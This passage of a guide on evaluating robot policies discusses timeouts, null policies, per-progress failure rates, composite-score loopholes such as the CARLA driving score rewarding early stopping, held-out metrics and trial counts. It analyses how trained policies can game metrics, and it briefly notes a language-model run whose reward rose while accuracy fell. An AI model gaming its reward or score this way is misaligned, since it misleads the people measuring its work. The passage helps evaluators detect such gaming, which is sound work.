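The six safe-learning algorithms all met the limit, so a report on compliance alone would rate them equally. Three of them earned no measurable reward. With CPO, the robot did part of the task within the limit, so the limit itself doesn't explain these zeros. CUP, one of the three, used 90% of its permitted cost, which suggests that its robot moved around without making progress. Zero reward therefore doesn't prove that a robot stood still, so the evaluator has to look at its movements.

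The same robot did even worse when it had to press a series of buttons. Six of the eight safe-learning algorithms kept within the cost limit, but none of those six earned more than 2% of PPO's reward. Results were much better when a robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. In these tasks, PPO-Lag reduced cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO. A robot can obey a speed limit by running more slowly, but among obstacles it has to find a safe route, which is harder to learn than staying put. Ji and colleagues warn that an overly cautious policy can perform badly.

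### Report successes, failures and timeouts separately

The cheapest test for avoidance is to sort every episode into one of three outcomes. Suppose an evaluator flies two drone policies 200 times each, with these results:

| | Landed | Crashed | Timed out | Trials without a crash | Trials with a landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 170 | 24 | 6 | 88% | 85% |
| Policy B | 118 | 2 | 80 | 99% | 59% |

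Policy B leads by 11 percentage points on trials without a crash and trails by 26 on landings. The first measure counts both landings and timeouts, so a drone that hovers for a minute gets the same credit as one that lands. Landings, timeouts and crashes always add up to 200, so a policy that crashes less often must land or time out more often, and the table shows which it did.

Two policies with similar success rates can also fail in different ways. Xu, Ren and colleagues (*RT-SAFE*, 2026) tested AI models that steer a robot along the sidewalks and crossings of a simulated city, among pedestrians and vehicles. They tested one of these models, Anthropic's Fable, on 36 difficult routes at several levels of reasoning effort. At the low level, Fable reached its destination on 32 routes. It collided with a vehicle in one of the four failures and used up its allowance of decisions in the other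 three. At the default level, it succeeded on 33 routes, and all three failures were collisions with vehicles.

The action counts show that at low effort the model waited or turned in 59% of its decisions, compared with 7% at the default level. Success rates of 89% and 92% don't reveal this difference.

The evaluator should also record what happened during each timeout. A drone that never approached the pad, one that descended and pulled up five times, and one that was a second away from landing all count as timeouts, but their policies need different fixes. The closest distance to the pad, the number of descents, and the progress in the last ten seconds are usually enough to distinguish them.

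### Run a policy that does nothing

A null policy shows how much of a score can be earned without skill. For a drone, the evaluator could write a few lines of code each for a program that holds position, one that switches the motors off and one that sends random commands. If the program that holds position scores close to the trained policy on some metric, that metric is weak evidence of skill.

The simulated humanoid studied by Mania and colleagues can score well without walking. It earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort. If it falls forward at the end, it earns slightly more than 5,000. Two earlier papers measured how fast an algorithm learned by when it reached a threshold, which was 2,500 points in one and 5,280 in the other. A humanoid can reach the lower threshold by standing for half an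 episode. Mania and colleagues argued that neither threshold was meaningful for walking and used 6,000 instead.

An evaluator can correct for this by measuring from the null score:

adjusted score = (policy − null) / (reference − null)

Mania and colleagues' best policies averaged over 11,500 points. A policy that scores 5,280 points has 46% of that score, but its adjusted score is only 4% with 5,000 as the null score and 11,500 as the reference.

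A learned reward needs a similar check. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced their trained discriminator with a constant positive reward and used no expert demonstrations. A simulated one-legged hopper still reached about a third of the expert's score. The hopper's scoring rule includes a survival bonus, so staying upright probably accounts for much of that score. Someone who saw only the score might have credited the discriminator with teaching the hopper to move like the expert.

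Doing nothing isn't always safe. In the most crowded version of the simulated city, Xu and colleagues counted an average of 40.7 collisions per episode, 34.3 of which happened while the model was still choosing its next move. The evaluator therefore has to run the null policy, which does nothing, and measure its failure rate. In a busy street, that rate also shows how many collisions a robot would have just by being there.

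### Divide failures by attempts and by progress

A policy that rarely tries has few opportunities to fail, so the evaluator should divide its failures by a measure of how much it did, such as the drone's number of landing attempts. The evaluator has to define an attempt before looking at the results, for example as any descent below 30 centimetres over the pad. If no timed-out flight included an attempt, policy A crashed in 24 of 194 attempts (12.4%) and policy B in 2 of 120 (1.7%).

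For a robot that travels, distance is a more natural measure. Xu and colleagues report collisions per 100 metres of progress along the route. They used it to compare policies trained in different ways, all built on the same small vision-language model, with a fixed delay of three seconds before each action:

| Policy | Reached destination | Collisions per episode | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
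| Model with instructions only | 25.0% | 9.16 | 17.8 |
| Imitation, always the likeliest action | 34.4% | 7.19 | 13.3 |
| Imitation, action drawn at random | 87.5% | 5.28 | 6.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert data | 78.1% | 2.81 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, expert data and its own | 87.5% | 1.59 | 2.0 |

The first imitation policy had 36% more collisions per episode than the second, but twice as many per 100 metres. The count per episode understates the difference because the first policy didn't get as far along its routes. In other cases, the count reverses the ranking. A robot that has one collision in ten metres and then stops looks safer per episode than one that has four collisions in 200 metres, although its rate per 100 metres is five times as high. Similarly, a car that stops early in a driving test commits few infractions because it covers less distance.

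Dividing by distance travelled would reward detours, as it does with the cost of transport, so progress along the route is a better divisor. If a robot makes no progress, its failure rate is undefined. The evaluator should report the lack of progress in words and leave the rate out of any average, because if a spreadsheet converts it to zero, the robot will rank first.

The two imitation policies in the table are the same network. At crossings with signals, it gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than moving. A robot that always took the most probable action could wait forever, while one that sampled from the probabilities soon set off. The network was trained to copy an expert's choices, without any reward, so this freezing wasn't reward gaming. An evaluator who finds a motionless policy should check how it selects its commands before blaming the reward.

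### Group the trials by difficulty

Policy B's crash rate per attempt is about a seventh of policy A's, but this doesn't establish that it lands more skilfully. It may only attempt the easy landings. Suppose 120 of the 200 trials took place in light wind and 80 in strong wind, the same for both policies. The overall totals for policy B are compatible with very different behaviour:

| | Light wind (120 trials) | Strong wind (80 trials) |
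|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 118 landed, 1 crashed, 1 timed out | 52 landed, 23 crashed, 5 timed out |
| Policy B, if it avoids strong wind | 116 landed, 2 crashed, 2 timed out | 2 landed, 0 crashed, 78 timed out |
| Policy B, if it often waits in any wind | 80 landed, 1 crashed, 39 timed out | 38 landed, 1 crashed, 41 timed out |

If policy B avoids strong wind, it has no advantage in the conditions where both policies fly. It crashed twice in light wind and policy A crashed once, a difference too small to be meaningful. Its low overall crash rate comes from avoiding strong wind, where policy A had 23 of its 24 crashes.

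If policy B instead waits regardless of wind strength, it crashed in one of 39 attempts in strong wind (3%), compared with 23 of 75 for policy A (31%). That would be good evidence of skill, and the designers would need to get the policy to use that skill more often.

The evaluator should form the groups from facts fixed before the flight, such as the forecast wind speed or the starting distance. Grouping by how long a flight took or how close it came to the pad would mix the policy's own choices into the measure of difficulty. Wide groups can also hide some selection, since policy B might attempt only the strong-wind landings that coincide with a lull. Starting both policies from the same positions with the same recorded gusts lets the evaluator compare them flight by flight, including the flights where only one attempted to land.

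### Change the time limit

A longer time limit distinguishes a slow policy from an idle one. Suppose the evaluator raises the drone's limit from 60 seconds to 120, and the battery can last that long. If most of policy B's 80 timeouts turn into landings, the policy was slow, and the original limit may have been too strict. If the drone is still hovering after 120 seconds, more time is unlikely to help.

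A shorter time limit exposes a policy that lands at the last second. If the drone can observe the remaining time, cutting the limit from 60 seconds to 30 will make it land just before 30 seconds instead of just before 60. That shift is strong evidence that the clock determines when it lands. Shortening the limit is a cleaner test of such a policy than lengthening it, because with a limit of 120 seconds the policy would see clock readings that never occurred in training. A policy that can't observe the time flies the same way until the episode is cut off, so the evaluator can work out the effect of a shorter limit from the existing flight logs.

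Retraining the policy with a different time limit tests the incentive itself. Under the undiscounted calculation, a shorter limit makes waiting less profitable. That doesn't hold for algorithms that add an estimate of future reward at the time limit. Reda and colleagues found that this method improved training, especially for two simulated robots that often reached the limit. With such an algorithm, the return from waiting doesn't depend on the limit, so the threshold for R stays at b / ((1 − γ)p). The designers would then have to change the bonus, the success reward or the discount factor.

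Evaluators can also stop idle episodes early and count them separately. In their comparison of trained policies, Xu and colleagues recorded a failure by *stagnation* if none of the robot's last 100 decisions had moved it at least 25 centimetres towards its next waypoint. A robot that shuffled forwards and backwards could escape this rule, so net progress is worth checking too. The reward for their reinforcement-learning policies also penalised waiting by deducting 0.1 points per second and 100 points for a failure. A hundred waits, including the delay before each one, last at least 400 seconds, so a robot that stagnates this way loses at least 140 points before discounting.

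### Start where waiting is impossible

The most direct test is to remove the safe option. For the drone, the evaluator could start episodes with only enough charge for 15 seconds of flight, so that hovering leads to a crash. For a walking robot, the evaluator could start episodes with the robot already off balance.

A policy that lands from most of these starts has the skill to land, and something in its reward or command selection keeps it from using that skill elsewhere. A crash is harder to interpret, because the policy may never have learned to land or the start may be unlike those in training.

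Reda and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar starting poses can lower a policy's score. A two-legged walker trained from nearly identical poses scored 2,459 from its usual start, but 644 when they drew its starting joint angles from 30% of the permitted range. A walker trained on these varied poses scored 2,359 from them, so the poses themselves weren't particularly difficult.

The evaluator should run a reference controller from the same starts to confirm that success is possible. It also helps to approach the extreme case in stages. For example, if a drone lands reliably when it starts with 40 seconds of charge, less reliably with 30 and never with 15, its policy probably has trouble landing quickly or flying on low charge. If the drone hovers until the battery is empty at every starting charge, it is more likely that the policy doesn't land at all.

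Varied starting poses can also fix this problem. Reda and colleagues' walker learned to stand still by holding constant joint angles. They trained it from a wider range of poses until it had learned a basic gait, then returned it to the usual start.

### When waiting is right

In some tests, avoiding failure is the task. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) tested whether a simulated four-legged robot could stay on its feet after a push. They abruptly changed its speed by 0.5 to 5 metres per second in six directions, and ran 100 episodes per policy for each combination of speed change and direction. The robot survived if it went 5.5 seconds without its body touching the ground or tilting too far. Reaching the time limit was therefore a success, and it would be a mistake to count these timeouts as evidence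 of reward gaming.

Banuş and colleagues' controller survived 77% of these episodes on average, compared with 50% for a controller based on a physical model. They chose survival as the main outcome because it is defined the same way for every controller and doesn't depend on what any of them was trained to maximise. Without the push, every controller survived every episode, so survival couldn't have distinguished them.

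The researchers point out that a robot can survive this test without resuming walking. A robot that froze in a stable stance after the push would pass. They measured speed and effort in separate trials without pushes, so those results confirm that the robot could walk, but not that it kept walking after a push. An evaluator could check this by measuring how long the robot takes to return to its commanded speed.

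A policy may also be right to decline a dangerous attempt, depending on what a failure costs. Suppose a delivery is worth $20, a crash costs $2,000, and flying home with the parcel costs $5. An attempt with success probability p is then worthwhile only if

20p − 2,000(1 − p) > −5

which requires p to be at least 98.8%. Policy A landed in 99% of its attempts in light wind but only 69% in strong wind, so it should have stayed away from the pad in strong wind. If policy B's timeouts were almost all in strong wind, its caution was sensible and its lower landing rate is no reason to reject it. If it also hovered through a third of the calm trials, it gave up deliveries that it could probably have made safely.

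The evaluator can test in simulation whether policy B was right to wait by returning the drone to each point where it began to wait and giving control to another policy. If the other policy usually crashes, waiting was justified. If it nearly always lands, policy B was too cautious or lacked a skill that the other policy has.

The calculation also assumes that a drone that declines a landing gets home. A drone that hovers until its battery is empty has only postponed its crash, but the 60-second limit hides this by ending the episode first. The designers can give the policy an explicit command to abandon the landing and return. The evaluator can then count safe returns as a fourth outcome and stop giving drones credit for caution when they hover until the time limit.

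## Combine the metrics without opening a new loophole

An evaluator who has measured landings, crashes, energy and time usually still has to name one best policy. Policy A landed in 85% of its 200 trials and crashed in 12%. Policy B landed in 59% and crashed in 1%. Any rule that ranks one above the other weighs crashes against landings, even if nobody states the weights, and a policy optimised on the resulting score can exploit them.

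Evaluators mostly use four rules:

| Rule | Trade it permits | How a policy can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Any loss on one metric for enough gain on another, at a fixed rate | Pile up whichever metric is cheapest to raise |
| Product | A percentage loss on one metric for a percentage gain on another | Avoid exposure to a factor that shrinks with every event |
| Pass-or-fail gates, then a ranking | Any margin above a gate for a better rank | Only just pass each gate |
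| Unmerged table | None until a person chooses | Excel on one metric and neglect the rest |

### Weighted sums

Suppose the evaluator scores each policy as its landing percentage minus w times its crash percentage. Policy A then scores 85 − 12w and policy B scores 59 − w, so policy A leads as long as w is below about 2.4. A drone that only hovers scores 0, so it beats policy A when w is above about 7.1 and policy B when w is above 59.

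At the earlier prices of $20 for a delivery and $2,000 for a crash, w is 100 and the hovering drone wins. This result is correct, not a loophole, because w came from real costs. If somebody had picked w because the totals looked reasonable, we couldn't be sure the result was correct.

Even a well-founded weight stays the same at every level of performance. The hundredth crash lowers the score as much as the first, and a large enough gain on one metric can offset any loss on another. This is how a few extra seconds of hovering offset the shortcut over a bystander's head.

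Another loophole appears when evaluators rescale their metrics before adding them. A common method gives the best policy in the comparison 1 on each metric and the worst 0. With only policies A and B, each is best on one metric, so they tie with a total of 1. Adding a third entry that switches its motors off and crashes every time raises policy A to 1.89 and policy B to 1.69, because their 11-point difference in crash rate counts for little on a scale that runs to 100%. If the third entry hovers instead, policy A stays at 1 and policy B rises to 1.61. A team could therefore decide the winner by choosing which useless policy to enter. Setting fixed reference values before the comparison prevents this.

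### Products

Multiplying the landing rate by the share of flights without a crash gives 0.75 for policy A and 0.58 for policy B. The hovering drone scores zero, however safe it is, because its landing rate is zero. A weighted sum could still give it credit for avoiding crashes, which is a good reason to use a product instead.

A factor that shrinks each time something goes wrong can open a loophole, because a policy can keep it high by doing less instead of driving better.

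### A driving score with its maximum at 1.2 kilometres

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which research teams submit policies that drive a simulated car along set routes. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score for a route as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty that starts at 1. Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the penalty by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, and each red light run by 0.7. A car that finishes its route but hits two vehicles and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6² × 0.7, or 25.2.

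Each route is long and contains about 100 difficult traffic scenarios. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle in one out of five scenarios has 20 collisions and scores 0.004 points.

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out what this does to the incentive to keep driving. Let L be the length of the route in kilometres and x the fraction that the car completes. Let I be the *infraction coefficient*, the factor by which the penalty shrinks over an average kilometre. The expected score is then approximately

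S(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

The first x grows steadily as the car drives on, while the power of I shrinks exponentially. The slope of the score is

dS/dx = 100 · I^(xL) · (1 + xL ln I)

Since I is below 1, its logarithm is negative. The slope starts out positive, reaches zero and then turns negative, so the score has a maximum at

x = −1 / (L ln I)

For their own policy, Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated L = 10.295 and I = 0.43. The logarithm of 0.43 is −0.844, so the maximum lies at x = 1 / (10.295 × 0.844) = 0.115, or 1.18 kilometres. The formula gives 4.2 points there and 0.02 points at the end of the route.

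Multiplying the optimal x by L gives the best stopping distance, −1 / ln I, which doesn't depend on L. A policy with this infraction rate should stop after 1.18 kilometres whether the route is five kilometres long or fifty. At that point its penalty has fallen to 1/e, about 0.37. Finishing the route is therefore best only for a policy whose penalty would still be above 0.37 at the end. On a route of 10.295 kilometres, this requires I to be at least 0.907, which allows no more than about two vehicle collisions on the whole route.

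### What stopping did to the score

Zimmerlin and colleagues put the calculation into practice with their policy, TransFuser++, which controls the car from camera images and laser scans. They added a rule that set the car's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres, measured with its speed sensor. Stopping carried no separate penalty, because the leaderboard ends a route when a car has done nothing for 180 seconds and keeps the score so far.

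They tested the rule on the 20 official validation routes, which are in a simulated town called Town13. One version of the policy had trained on data from that town and another had not:

| Training data | Stopping rule | Route completed | Penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | No | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| All towns | Yes | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Town13 withheld | No | 50.2% | 0.10 | 1.08 |
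| Town13 withheld | Yes | 10.9% | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping multiplied the score by more than five in the first pair and by about 3.5 in the second. Each figure is a mean over three evaluations. The researchers report that identical policies can differ by more than one point between leaderboard submissions, but both gains are well above that.

The score without the stopping rule is much higher than the formula predicts because the formula gives every route the average infraction rate. Real routes vary, and a few with very low infraction rates can contribute most of the mean score. This variation also explains why multiplying the average completion by the average penalty multiplier (68.5 × 0.04 = 2.7) doesn't reproduce the score of 0.96. CARLA multiplies the two values for each route and then averages the results, and the routes on which the car drove furthest tended to have the lowest multipliers.

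Engineers added the stopping rule. TransFuser++ learned by imitating a rule-based driver and never received the driving score as a reward, so this was not a case of a policy learning to game its reward. However, the two policies in the table differ only in whether they stop, and the one that stops scores higher. An algorithm that trained a policy to maximize the score would therefore move towards stopping for the same reason the engineers did. The policy would need only some indication of how far it had driven to learn when to stop.

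A learned policy could even improve on the engineers' rule by choosing where to stop. Suppose the next scenario is 100 metres long and the only risk is one collision with a vehicle, with probability q. Driving on from a distance of d kilometres pays only if

(d + 0.1)(1 − 0.4q) > d

The policy should accept a collision risk of up to 23% after one kilometre, but no more than 5% after five. Its earlier collisions don't affect this decision because they reduce the scores for continuing and stopping by the same factor. Such a policy would drive through the easy scenarios and stop before the first hard one.

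More than one team did this. CARLA announced that participants had learned over time that the best approach was to end the simulation partway through the route. Zimmerlin and colleagues point out that none of the good entries on the secret test routes completed more than 18.1% of the distance, and conclude that all of them stopped early, explicitly or implicitly. Low completion is weaker evidence than the announcement, because a car stuck behind an obstacle also completes little of its route.

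### Two repairs

Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a *normalised driving score* that uses the infraction rate per kilometre in place of the total count:

S(x) = 100 · x · I

With I constant, the score rises linearly along the route and is highest at the end. The version of TransFuser++ trained on all towns scores 4.94 if it keeps driving. Multiplying its published averages suggests it would score about 2 if it stopped.

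Because the new formula raised all the scores, the researchers also made the penalties harsher for this comparison by multiplying each factor by 0.2. This changed the relative severity of the infractions. Under the original factors, running two red lights lowers the score about as much as hitting a pedestrian (0.7² = 0.49, compared with 0.5). After rescaling, the factors are 0.14 for a red light and 0.10 for a pedestrian, so running a single red light lowers the score nearly as much as hitting a pedestrian. Raising every factor to the same power would have lowered the scores without changing the infractions' relative severity.

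The straight line also holds only if infractions occur at the same rate along the whole route. Suppose a car drives the first eight kilometres of a ten-kilometre route without an infraction but would hit two vehicles in the last two kilometres. With the harsher penalties, it scores 80 if it stops before them and 65 if it finishes.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) adopted the normalised score for the long validation routes and kept the official score for two benchmarks with shorter ones. Its planner completed 90.6% of the long routes, close to the 92.4% of the rule-based driver it had imitated, but its normalised score was 28.6 against the driver's 61.6, a gap that completion alone would have hidden. The planner reads the positions of other road users directly from the simulator, so its lead over the camera-based TransFuser++ is weak evidence of which drives better with the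 same information.

The organisers chose a different repair. In version 2.1, introduced in March 2025, the penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is its weight. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the weight at 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. The car with two vehicle collisions and one red light now scores 100 / 2.8, or 35.7. CARLA calls the new penalty linear, but it is a reciprocal, and the difference matters for what the formula can still reward.

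The next table applies all three formulas to a car that hits 1.65 vehicles per kilometre and commits no other infractions, which corresponds to I = 0.43. The route is again 10.295 kilometres long, and the normalised score uses the original factors.

| Distance driven | Version 2.0 | Normalised | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 km | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Half the route | 0.6 | 21.5 | 7.2 |
| Whole route | 0.02 | 43.0 | 7.7 |

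### What version 2.1 could still reward

For a car with a constant infraction rate, the version 2.1 score never falls as the car drives farther, but it flattens out. In the table, the second half of the route adds only half a point, and the car hits eight or nine vehicles in that half.

Stopping early can still earn a higher score than finishing if the hard part of the route comes late, although the CARLA team expected that it would no longer work. A car that drives the first half without an infraction and then stops scores 50. If it goes on to finish with two vehicle collisions, it scores 100 / 2.4, or 41.7. In general, driving on raises the score only if the percentage gain in distance exceeds the percentage increase in 1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ.

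The reciprocal also gives a car less reason to avoid infractions once it has many. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score of a car with a clean record, but if the car's infractions already add up to 9, the score drops by only 9%. Its score still rises if the collision lets it drive more than 10% farther in total. Under version 2.0, every pedestrian hit halved the score, regardless of earlier infractions. At the infraction rate in the table, the sum passes 9 and reaches about 12 by the end of the route.

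CARLA also penalizes slow driving, but only to a limit. It adds at most 0.4 to the sum each time the car completes a quarter of the route at an unsuitable speed. Driving too slowly for the whole route therefore adds at most 1.6, which is less than three vehicle collisions would add. Whether a policy that drives this slowly to avoid three collisions is gaming the score or driving sensibly depends on what the designers want from it.

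An evaluator can check a composite score for such weak points before publishing it. They can plot the score against the length of the attempt for several failure rates, try a route with all its difficulty at the end, and calculate how much one more failure lowers the score of a policy that has already failed many times. None of these checks requires a trained policy.

### Gates, then a ranking

A gate is a minimum standard that a policy must meet before the evaluator ranks it. If the drone's gate is a crash rate of at most 2%, policy A is disqualified however many extra landings it makes. This makes gates the natural way to treat a constraint. CARLA also uses a gate, requiring a policy to reach a minimum driving score on a simpler qualifying route before its team can enter the main competition. Because that score is a composite, a policy can still offset a weak result on one component with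 a strong result on another, to the extent the score allows.

At least one gate has to require the task itself, for example a landing rate of 50% or more. If the only gate is for safety and the evaluator uses energy use to rank the policies that pass, a drone that never takes off ranks first, because it doesn't crash and uses no energy.

Policies that train against a gate tend to pass it only narrowly. If every landing must leave 20% of the battery's charge and the ranking rewards speed, the fastest policy may land with 20.1% each time, and a slightly stronger headwind would push it below the limit. The evaluator should report the margin by which each policy passed.

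Gates on single episodes also ignore how badly an episode fails. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short CARLA routes, an episode succeeds only if the car finishes without any infraction. As Gerstenecker and colleagues note, the severity of a failure doesn't affect this success rate. Running one red light fails an episode just as injuring three pedestrians does. A policy trained on this measure would have no incentive to drive carefully after its first infraction, because nothing later in the episode could change the result. Reporting infractions for failed episodes as well makes those later infractions count in the evaluation.

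Training rewards can use gates too. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a language-model training run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Once a model starts to game a reward with several components, Verma advises making that reward depend on a correct answer.

### Leave the table unmerged

The evaluator can also keep the metrics separate and remove only the policies that nobody should choose. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Any weighted sum with positive weights would rank the dominating policy higher, so the evaluator can safely discard the other whatever the user's priorities. The remaining policies form the *non-dominated set*.

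Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, gave TransFuser++ an extra input, a network's estimate of how likely a collision is. They tested it on the validation routes with the version 2.1 penalty and no early stopping:

| Version | Route completed | Collisions per km | Penalty | Driving score |
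|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.3% | 1.647 | 0.182 | 4.44 |
| Fine-tuned with the extra input | 41.9% | 1.609 | 0.217 | 5.07 |
| Trained from scratch with the extra input | 46.4% | 1.583 | 0.199 | 4.88 |

Both new versions dominate the original, but neither dominates the other. The version trained from scratch drove further and collided less often per kilometre, but it has the lower driving score. Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions. The extra distance probably contributes too, because the penalty counts infractions without dividing them by distance. The version trained from scratch covered 111.5 kilometres, compared with 104.3 for the fine-tuned one, so it had about 177 collisions to the other's 168 despite its lower rate. The driving scores alone don't show that the ranking depends on whether infractions are divided by distance.

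The obvious way to exploit a non-dominated set is to score extremely well on one metric. The hovering drone never crashes, so no policy that crashes even once can dominate it, and it stays in the set although it never lands. Gates should therefore be applied first, so that the comparison covers only policies that do the task.

The set also grows as the evaluator adds metrics. Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, tested four control systems, C1 to C4, on three simulated robots that had to reach a goal. Each robot made 30 attempts with each system, and the researchers measured time in simulation steps:

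| System | Efficiency score (higher is better) | Mean of slowest tenth | Median for the third robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.310 | 330.0 steps | 46.5 steps |
| C2 | 0.339 | 313.3 steps | 48.0 steps |
| C3 | 0.339 | 127.3 steps | 56.0 steps |
| C4 | 0.431 | 151.8 steps | 54.5 steps |

On the first two metrics, only C3 and C4 are in the non-dominated set. C4 is more efficient overall, but two of its attempts took 232 and 288 steps, so C3 is better in the slowest tenth. Adding the third metric returns C1 and C2 to the set, because no system then dominates any other. The median for C2 also excludes that robot's one timeout. A team that wants its policy in the non-dominated set can usually find a metric that puts it there. The evaluator should therefore fix the list of metrics before seeing the results and be able to say why a user would care about each one.

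Dominance does not protect against a gap that all the metrics share. For example, the household robot's two metrics both left out the kitchen.

Someone still has to choose between C3 and C4, and between a drone that lands more often and one that crashes less. An operator who needs a guaranteed arrival time would choose C3. Keeping the metrics separate lets the person who bears the consequences make that choice with the relevant figures. If a competition needs a single score, the organisers can publish its components alongside it. Anyone who looked beyond the driving score could see that route completion had fallen from 68.5% to 11.5%.

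### Keep some metrics out of training

A metric is independent evidence about a policy only if nobody has used it to produce that policy. This excludes metrics used in the reward and, less obviously, metrics used to choose between trained policies.

Suppose a team trains 20 drone policies that all land 80% of the time, and flies each one 100 times. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The best of the 20 will score around 87%, and the team will pick it. If the team flies that policy another 100 times, the estimate from the new flights alone will be about 80%.

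New flights correct for luck but not for gaming. If one of the 20 policies scores well by landing and then tipping over, and the metric doesn't register the tipping, the policy will score just as well on the new flights. To detect this, the evaluator needs a *held-out metric*, one that played no part in the reward or in the choice between policies, such as the condition of the drone's parcel.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. In three of their four systems, a selection algorithm decides how a language model should revise each robot's policy between attempts. The algorithm learns from a score that is zero for a failure and otherwise equals the shortest conceivable time, 20 steps, divided by the time the robot took. The efficiency score in the table is the average of this score, so Dong and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic "rather than independent validation".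 The fourth system, C1, doesn't use the selection algorithm, so comparing it with the others on efficiency favours the systems that optimise it.

Their other metrics only partly help. C4 also had the lowest median time, 42 steps against 56 to 69 for the others, and the selection algorithm never received a median. But the median, the efficiency score and the slowest tenth all come from the same record of completion times. If a robot could save time by cutting a corner dangerously, all three would improve. Holding out a second measure of path length adds little for the same reason. A count of near misses would be a better held-out metric.

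A held-out metric becomes less useful for detecting gaming as the team revises policies in response to it. Suppose the evaluator rejects a policy because its parcels arrive damaged, and the team retrains until they arrive intact. The team has now selected the policy partly on parcel damage, so that metric is still worth reporting but can no longer show whether the policy has found some other way around the task. The evaluator should record which metrics the team has seen and how often, and hold at least one back until the team has settled on a final policy.

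Public benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale. Koran and colleagues used the 20 validation routes because CARLA's official test server, with its secret routes, was inactive. Every team that does the same can check its score on those routes after each change and keep the changes that raise it. A measurement that no team has optimized for, such as passengers' ratings of the ride, would be more informative than a more precise driving score.

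## Run enough trials under changed conditions

Suppose one drone policy lands in 45 of 50 trials and another in 40. Their ranking could reverse if an evaluator flew each another 50 times. If every flight took place in calm air, neither figure measures how well the policies handle wind.

### What 50 trials can establish

A measured success rate is an estimate of the policy's long-run rate. A *95% confidence interval* puts a range around that estimate, using a method whose ranges contain the long-run rate about 95% of the time. A common choice for success rates is the *Wilson interval*, which works reasonably well even with few trials. If p is the measured rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, its endpoints are, as in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026),

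(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Landings | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

A policy that lands in nine of ten trials could be excellent or mediocre. Halving the width of the confidence interval for its success rate takes roughly four times as many trials.

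The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the drone makes all 50 flights on one afternoon in the same steady breeze, the evaluator has tested only one kind of weather. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) simulates factory robots that do one job after another without a reset. These jobs aren't independent either, because each one starts with the factory as earlier jobs left it. Counting them as independent trials would make the interval too narrow, so the evaluator should count whole runs instead.

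Even a policy with a perfect safety record in testing may have a substantial crash rate. If a policy crashes with probability c, the chance of 50 flights without a crash is (1 − c)⁵⁰, which is still 5% when c is 5.8%. Fifty such flights therefore rule out only crash rates above about 5.8% at 95% confidence (one-sided, because only the upper limit matters). After n flights without a crash, this limit is approximately 3/n. In the earlier delivery example, landing was worthwhile only if the crash rate was at most about 1.2%. Showing that with the same confidence takes 241 flights without a crash, or about 380 with one crash.

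### How many trials a comparison needs

The intervals for 45 and 40 landings overlap between 79% and 89%. The evaluator should test the difference directly, because overlap doesn't prove that the policies are equal. If both had the same long-run landing rate, a gap this large would occur about one time in six. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example with real robots making pancakes. One policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the other in 11 of 17, which left a probability of 0.11 that the second was better.

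According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This allows a 5% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing one that does. The same calculation for 80% and 90% gives about 200.

Starting both policies from the same states can reduce the number of trials needed, because the evaluator can ignore every start on which the policies agree. Suppose the first policy lands from 45 of 50 shared starts and the second from 40. If the first lands from every start where the second does, they disagree on five starts, all in favour of the first. Two equally good policies that disagreed on five starts would split them at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. If the policies instead disagree on nine starts, with seven favouring the first and two the second, the figure is 18%, although the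 success rates are the same.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the two policies disagree on 30% of the starts. The survey found no published figure for how often policies disagree, and it does not test its proposed protocol on a robot.

### One policy or many training runs

These calculations all describe already trained policies. Training also depends on chance, because the network begins with random weights and explores at random. Repeating it with a different *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, produces a different policy. As *Reverse to Advance* (2026) points out, a Wilson interval for one policy's trials doesn't measure this variation.

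*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found that the seed had a large effect on a low-cost robot arm. Four policies trained with the same recipe failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of 10 episodes. Policies with identical failure rates would differ this much only about one time in a thousand. When the arm did start, the success rates were compatible with a common rate (1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10). Someone who tested only the fourth policy wouldn't have discovered that the recipe often produces policies that fail to start.

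The evaluator should repeat whatever the claim generalises over:

| Claim | What to repeat |
|---|---|
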